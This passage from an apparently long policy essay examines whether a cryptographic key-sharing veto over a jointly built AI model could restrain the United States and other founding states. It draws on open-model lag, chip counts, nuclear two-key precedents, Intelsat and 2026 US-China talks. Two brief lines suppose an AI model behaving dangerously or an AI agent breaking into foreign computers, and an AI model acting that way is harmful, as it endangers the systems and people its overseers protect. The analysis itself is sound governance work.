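The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When they required the open model to score higher, the average lag was six months. They also found an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's capability index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

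A government denied a new model from its release date might wait even longer, because the measure counts back only to the last day the older closed model was the best available. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the index. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came close in January 2026 with 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. By those scores, a government denied GPT-5 would have waited between six and eight months for an open substitute.

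The index may also make open models look better than they are. Edwards and Emberson point to evidence that open models do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. The comparison also leaves out some of the best closed models, which their developers haven't released.

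The wait depends on what the government wants the model for. In cyber operations, open models trail frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to UK government tests reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

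Those averages can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model announced in July 2026. K3 completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times, so a state that wanted this ability could not yet have used K3 as a substitute.

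Developers could also stop releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough, which would lengthen the lag. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They advise governments that depend on such models to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the computers to run them.

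### Learning from the shared model's answers

Developers can train one model on the answers of another, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires access to the shared model, so a state can't use it if its partners block the first release. Once the project has deployed the model, every member that uses it collects answers that could help train a substitute.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the computation used in a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the computation used to train the model it learned from. Distillation could therefore take less computation than the table suggests, though the distilled model might be weaker than the original.

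*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists possible safeguards, including protected hardware, output watermarks, registries of model origins, and legal liability. These would do little against a government. Protected hardware hides the weights but still has to deliver the model's answers, and a watermark can show only afterwards that somebody copied the answers.

A limit on the number of answers would work better, and secure computation is slow enough to impose one. Under the earlier projection for PUMA, a hundred 10-gigabit lines could support six tokens per second, so collecting a billion tokens would take more than five years. A model in an enclave runs at almost normal speed, so the founders would have to set a quota.

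### Who can build a substitute

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They also report chip counts for known clusters in October 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

Suppose the vetoed model took 100 days to train on 100,000 such chips, and each government could devote a tenth of its country's chips to training a copy. A country with few chips would finish sooner if it first waited for more efficient methods. The last column gives the shortest total time, including any wait, if efficiency improves threefold to sixfold each year.

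| | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time if training starts at once | Shortest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 3 months | 3 months |
| China | 231,000 | 14 months | 12–14 months |
| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 | 42 months | 19–26 months |

These times are illustrative, since a government in a hurry could use far more than a tenth of the chips. The result for China is probably too high. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

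The last row combines six countries, four of which are founders of the nine-member project (Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan). One country alone would take much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China, and conclude that no third state is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. Besides chips, a state attempting this would need large amounts of electricity and the know-how that the leading laboratories have built up over years.

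Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about middle powers that work together. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, and 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of those researchers, however, have moved to American companies and may not want to return. Woodward and Rogoyski put one American data centre, Colossus 2, at about 550,000 chips, more than all five gigafactories together. The EU would also have to import its chips, mostly from American suppliers.

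For most of the founders, the quickest substitute would therefore be an open-weight model, about four to eight months behind and available only if somebody chose to publish it. They could buy access to a closed American model instead, but the US government can withdraw that access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

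The United States has the chips, the companies and probably most of the staff who trained the shared model. It could train a replacement in about three months or switch immediately to another American company's model. The veto is therefore less effective against the United States, which it was meant to restrain, than against any other founder. It would be far more effective against New Zealand, but nobody expects New Zealand to seize the project.

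### When a few months matter

Even a short delay could be valuable if AI is advancing quickly. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 3.5 points in three months, almost half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A government that spent three months retraining would lose a good part of its lead over China, if that lead is still about seven months. The risk of that loss might deter a government that wanted to seize the model to stay ahead.

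In the nine-member project, the other founders could spend three months repairing vulnerable software, moving their own machines out of American data centres, or negotiating. AISI, the British institute that took part in OpenMined's trial, similarly argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders who can use the best closed systems a chance to act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

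This works only if the defecting government has no substitute ready on the first day. Rapid progress also weakens longer vetoes, because better training methods make it possible to build a substitute sooner. The reply is therefore persuasive for a delay of a few months at a critical moment, but it doesn't justify relying on the lock for years.

### What a ban on outside training requires

Under Forethought's plan, members promise not to train frontier models elsewhere. If they kept that promise, the United States would have no equally good American model to use instead, which would close the largest gap in the veto. But the other founders would need some way to check that the United States was complying.

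*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what checking would involve. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. The draft agreement goes further than the project would need, since it has no exception for a joint developer, but a narrower ban would require many of the same measures.

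Preventing substitute models would first require a limit on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some models that are already public exceeded the upper limit in training, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors would then have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing ones through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and tracking new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Inside, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, because chips that could report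 this reliably don't yet exist.

Smuggling shows how difficult this would be. Gomes describes a network that falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, this is roughly 5,000 chips, far too few to copy a frontier model quickly. But a government could hide more chips than a criminal network could.

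The ban would also have to cover some research. If training became three to six times more efficient each year, after 11 to 18 months developers could match gpt-oss-120b without exceeding 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into such improvements. The founders could instead keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

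In the nine-member project, the inspectors would also have to monitor the project's own computers. Because these would exist to train frontier models, an unauthorised run could look much like an authorised one. The inspectors would therefore need to account for the work of every large group of chips and for any weights that left the building.

A ban limited to the nine founders would leave out China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China, unenforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. China could also publish its model's weights, which would give every founder a substitute, even one the others had locked out. For the veto to last longer, the ban would have to include China and eventually every country able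 to train such models.

Even a worldwide ban couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded, so the veto would cover only what the shared model can do beyond the best of those models. This advantage could last for years with a ban but would probably disappear within months without one.

Whether states would keep to the ban is a political question. If the United States expelled the inspectors and began training again, it would still need about three months on the assumptions above. The ban would have kept it from preparing a substitute in secret, and the other founders would know from the expulsion that those three months had begun.

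## Why the veto depends on political agreement

Three months of warning would help the other founders only if their governments agreed on how to use the time, and cryptography can't make them agree. Withholding a key share doesn't keep soldiers out of a data centre, protect officials from pressure or hold another government to a treaty. The United States could also pressure the other founders to hand over their shares. Seven of the other eight rely on American defence guarantees (the exception is New Zealand, to which the United States suspended its treaty obligations in 1986). If Washington threatened to withdraw its protection, it would need only five of the eight to give in, because shares handed over under threat still work.

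A state can also leave the agreement. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning, but neither talks nor sanctions prevented the test.

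One could argue from these cases that founders who trust one another don't need a technical veto, and that founders who don't trust one another will find a way around it. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this argument, because allies who only partly trusted one another have shared control of them since the 1950s.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. American officers kept custody of the warheads because American law prohibited giving nuclear weapons to another country. A British officer had to turn one key to start the launch, and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that launching would be "a matter for joint decision".

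A few American officers held the American key on an RAF base in Britain. British troops could have taken it by force, so the second key protected the warheads only as long as Britain had good reasons not to seize it. Britain had such reasons because it depended on the United States for spare parts, intelligence and the nuclear cooperation that the two countries had just resumed. With the lock in place, Britain could not fire the missiles alone without openly attacking an ally's officers.

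The veto also covered only these 60 missiles. Britain had its own nuclear bombers, and the United States had a far larger arsenal elsewhere, so either government could have started a nuclear war without the other's key. Similarly, a founder locked out of the shared model could use a different one.

The keys were still useful because they satisfied American law and let Harold Macmillan's government tell Parliament that nobody could launch the missiles from Britain without the government's consent. Without them, the two governments might not have reached an agreement. They also guarded against mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the RAF had nearly all the Thors ready to fire, and an unauthorised launch would have needed officers from both countries.

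The United States had similar two-key arrangements for its Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. To help end the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the missiles from Turkey, without first asking the Turkish government. Turkey could block a launch, but it could not make the United States keep the missiles there. Similarly, a founder could use its key share to stop others from decrypting the weights, but not to oblige anyone to keep running the model for it.

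### Codes on American bombs

By 1960 the United States had also stationed nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. American officers had custody of the bombs, but their control was sometimes weak. Members of Congress who toured the bases late that year found allied planes on the runway, loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, with a single American sentry on guard.

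In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe, so that a bomb wouldn't arm without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. An ally that overpowered the sentry would get a bomb it couldn't immediately use.

Only the United States held the codes, so the links gave its allies no veto. The allies had influence because they could refuse to send their aircraft and pilots. NATO has combined the American technical lock with this ordinary power to refuse for more than sixty years.

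The host state remained a worry. Analysts believed that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey. After the failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off mains power to the base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. The codes would have delayed anyone who seized a bomb, but Turkey was still a NATO member and had little to gain from trying to seize one.

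A lock also depends on the people who run it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the crews could ignore the lock. Governments that left their shares in the operator's safe for convenience would create a similar weakness.

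Ukraine is the closest precedent for a host state seizing a locked asset. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, while Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had engineers who had built some of the missiles, and it might have learned to bypass the locks given enough time. In January 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, financial help and security assurances, and the last ones left in 1996. The locks gave Ukraine, Russia and the United States time to negotiate, but the terms they offered one another decided the outcome. Russia later broke its assurances by attacking Ukraine, and any state considering trading a veto for promises will probably remember that.

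A lock that is good enough for a bomb might be too weak for a model, because someone who decrypts the weights once can run them on any number of computers, while defeating the lock on a bomb yields only that one bomb.

### The fleet that NATO never built

The closest precedent for the nine-member project is the Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that the United States proposed to its NATO allies in the early 1960s. The 1963 plan was for 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. The participating countries would have owned the fleet jointly, and each ship would have had sailors from at least three of them, so that no government could easily take a ship for itself. The mixed crews would have had physical custody, and firing would have needed the consent of the United States and the other main participants.

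An American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, sailed successfully with a crew from several NATO countries from 1964 to 1965, but the governments could not agree on who would decide to fire the proposed Multilateral Force's missiles. If the United States kept its veto, its allies would be paying for missiles they couldn't use without American consent, but if it gave up the veto, a group that included West Germany could use nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union and several NATO members strongly opposed. France rejected the plan and Britain proposed a different one. At the end of 1964, President Johnson stopped pressing for the Multilateral Force.

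After failing to agree on something stronger, the NATO allies accepted consultation and set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966. Its members discuss nuclear policy and plans, but membership gives them no key and no joint ownership of the weapons, so the American veto stayed in place.

The nuclear record gives little reason to expect a leading power to accept a joint veto. The United States accepted a British key on 60 missiles when it had many others, but it never gave its allies a veto over its whole arsenal. The nine-member project would require roughly that concession if the shared model were the only frontier model its members could use.

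### What a lock adds to an agreement

The nuclear cases also show that the simple argument against locks is too strong. Governments usually trust one another only partly, and an election can change how much. Britain and the United States, for example, trusted each other enough to share missiles but still wanted two keys.

A lock helps by forcing a defector to act openly. If the project's contractor held the weights in usable form, an American agency could ask for private access, and the other eight founders might never hear of it. If the weights were usable only inside enclaves that inspectors watched, the agency would have to open the machines or obtain shares from foreign governments. Either would be hard to hide or explain as a mistake.

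Taking over the model would also involve more people. A president would need soldiers, engineers and lawyers, many of whom would know that the order broke a treaty. Some might refuse, resign or tell the press. If one official at the contractor could unlock the weights, that official alone would decide whether to obey.

The same protection works against accidents and rash decisions. No founder can unlock the weights alone, so an angry leader, a bribed minister or an employee who misreads an order cannot release them. A founder could also divide its own share. Germany, for example, could split its share between the chancellor, the Bundestag and a court, so that a foreign government could not get it by threatening only the chancellor.

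A lock gives the other founders some time to respond, and they would use it better if they had agreed on a response beforehand. A treaty could provide that if any member expelled inspectors, the others would immediately stop servicing that member's chipmaking machines, let its chip licences expire and move their own data. North Korea's case suggests that a group without such a plan can spend years discussing what to do. A plan is also a stronger deterrent if a government considering defection can read it first.

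These benefits depend on nobody having kept a usable copy. Founders with a share may also feel safe and insist less on inspections, even though the share offers little protection without them. A smaller founder that had to choose would probably do better to ask for permanent inspectors in the American data centres than for one of nine key shares.

### Hold-outs and the price of consent

A veto lets a state ask for something in return for not using it. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to approve. Turkey's parliament withheld its approval until January 2024. Within days of its vote, the US government approved the sale to Turkey of F-16 fighters and related equipment worth $23 billion. Hungary took even longer to approve, and Sweden joined in March.

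This problem is smaller under a threshold rule than under unanimity. Suppose five of the nine founders want to release a model, the release is worth $10 billion to each of them, and the other four don't care either way. The five need only one more share. If the four negotiate separately, each knows that the five can go to one of the others, so the price should fall close to zero. Under a unanimity rule, each of the four could demand a separate payment.

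But the four could also agree to sell only as a group and ask for almost $50 billion in total. The four founders from the chip supply chain might well do this, because they have similar interests and exactly enough shares to block. Instead of money, they might ask for guaranteed access to the model, military support or a concession on trade.

A government might also refuse because its experts had found the model dangerous, and the rule exists partly to allow such refusals. The other founders may be unable to tell a sincere objection from a bargaining position, particularly if the evidence is secret. They could reduce this doubt by requiring a state that blocks a release to explain its reasons to a technical panel, but the state could still withhold its share whatever the panel concluded.

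Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled the project, had a way to end deadlocks. Under its first agreements the United States had 60.1% of the votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everybody knew how a vote would turn out.

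A key-sharing scheme can't lower its own threshold after 60 days, but the founders could get a similar effect by giving a tenth share to a neutral trustee. If a deadlock lasted 60 days, the trustee would release its share, and five founders could then unlock the weights. The trustee would have to be very reliable, since releasing its share early would let five founders unlock the weights before the 60 days were over. The arrangement would also weaken the veto against the United States, which would need only four of the other founders after 60 days.

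Sixty days is too long in an emergency. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack is shutting down hospitals, and the shared model could find a defence but is locked. Six governments in different time zones would have to assess the attack, take legal advice and find the officials who hold their shares. The founders could agree on an emergency rule with a lower threshold and a 48-hour licence. But they would need to decide who could declare an emergency, and a government that wanted to avoid the normal rule would have a reason to declare one.

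If the model itself began behaving dangerously while running under short licences, a deadlock over renewal would stop it, which is the safer outcome. But the same deadlock could cut off hospitals and power grids that had come to depend on the model. The founders should therefore decide what happens to each important use if they fail to agree, and keep an older model available for services that must not stop.

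### Getting the United States to join, or doing without it

The veto matters only if the United States joins the project and stays in it. MacAskill's note for Forethought relies on incentives and threats to achieve this. The other countries would share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee the project priority access to advanced chips. If the United States refused, they could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines or supply them to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. MacAskill adds that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

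He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so would give up little. This second argument is weaker for the cryptographic veto, because the veto is meant to limit American control over the most important decisions.

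The threats also matter after the project starts. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. If the United States seized the project, these countries could cut off these supplies whether or not anyone had encrypted the weights. An embargo works slowly, since the United States could keep running its existing chips. A lock on the weights that delayed the United States would therefore complement an embargo that hurt it later.

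Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States could have built the satellite system alone but chose to share it, mainly to win support abroad during the Cold War. The other members accepted terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The later agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system. Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement and follows the same plan. But a lead in AGI might let the United States ignore its allies in a way that its lead in satellites did not in 1973, so the smaller founders should probably settle the terms they care about most at the start.

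Abecassis and colleagues at Oxford want middle powers to form their own partnership to build advanced AI. These countries could begin without American consent, and even an imperfect project would give them something to bargain with. MacAskill includes such a project, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats he lists. But the partners would still need American chips and would start well behind.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom suggests that existing companies should develop AGI and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. This would be much easier to set up than a nine-member project because it uses laws and markets that already work and needs no new international body. Investors in many countries would profit if the companies did well. However, shareholders depend on the courts of the country where the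 company is based. If the US government took over an American AI company, foreign investors might get compensation, but they couldn't stop the government from using the model.

In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield proposes combining four institutions: stricter national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to check that regulation, an agreement that advanced chips go only to countries with certified regulation, and a joint project between the United States and its allies. His plan sensibly relies more on chips than on encrypted weights, because inspectors can count chips more easily than copies of a file. The chip agreement would put strong pressure on countries that import chips, but less on the United States, whose companies design them. To restrain the United States, its allies in the chip supply chain would have to use their leverage against their most powerful partner.

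### Deterrence and a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect fear of sabotage to restrain states. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and moving on to physical strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that states already have the means to carry out such sabotage.

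The threat of sabotage has a clear advantage over a shared key, since rivals don't need the target's permission. It could also restrain the United States after the country had left a treaty. But rivals have to notice the project in time and guess correctly how close it is to success, and a mistake could start a war. Sabotage also works better against a long training run in a few large data centres than against finished weights, which a government can copy to many places. Most of the nine founders would be very reluctant to attack the United States, their main protector, so a threat from China would be more credible.

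A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence includes off-switches that several states would control together. These could be less dangerous than sabotage because they would stop machines without damaging them and the states would have agreed beforehand on when to use them. But a country would have to let others install the switches on its machines and inspect them afterwards. The proposal therefore needs the leading state's consent at the start, just as the shared key does.

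Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would stop anyone from building the most advanced model, which would avoid the question of who controls it. There would be no new frontier weights to share, and no founder would have to trust the host of a joint project. Monitoring would also be simpler because there would be no authorised frontier runs to allow for. But governments would have to give up the benefits they expect from a joint project, and the United States and China would both have to agree. The agreement could be the better choice for governments that think nobody can yet build such a system safely, while those that mainly fear domination by one country have more reason to prefer joint control.

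These plans can be combined. A group of middle powers could start its own project, use it to bargain for a place in an American one, and accept a shared key as one safeguard among several. Deterrence would still play a role whatever the treaty said. Every plan that includes a joint model requires the leading state to accept limits while it is still ahead, and the events of 2026 give some indication of how willing it is to do so.

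### The diplomacy of 2026

No government is known to have proposed shared custody of model weights. The agreements governments reached in 2026 commit them to much less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and gives foreign governments no say.

The United States and China had already held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

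As of 28 November, there appears to be no public confirmation that the officials held that meeting. It was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Trump and Xi had discussed AI separately in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit.

The incident channel could be useful without any agreement on who controls the models. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the first country's government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. These are much smaller commitments than letting another state block the use of a model.

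In Shenzhen the presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance. The understanding has no technical lock or inspections to back it, so it is weaker than any of the nuclear arrangements.

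Experts don't expect the United States and China to agree on much more soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

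Political positions can change quickly, though. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). MacAskill wrote his proposal so that a worked-out plan would exist if leaders suddenly wanted one.

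Other American policies conflict with his plan. The plan would let members buy the most advanced chips, and it invites China to become a member, but Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips. Four days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced ones. The plan also puts half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States, but Trump said at the press conference where he announced the guardrails that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, the other founders would have to build their half without the companies that know most about doing so, or let the United States host nearly everything.
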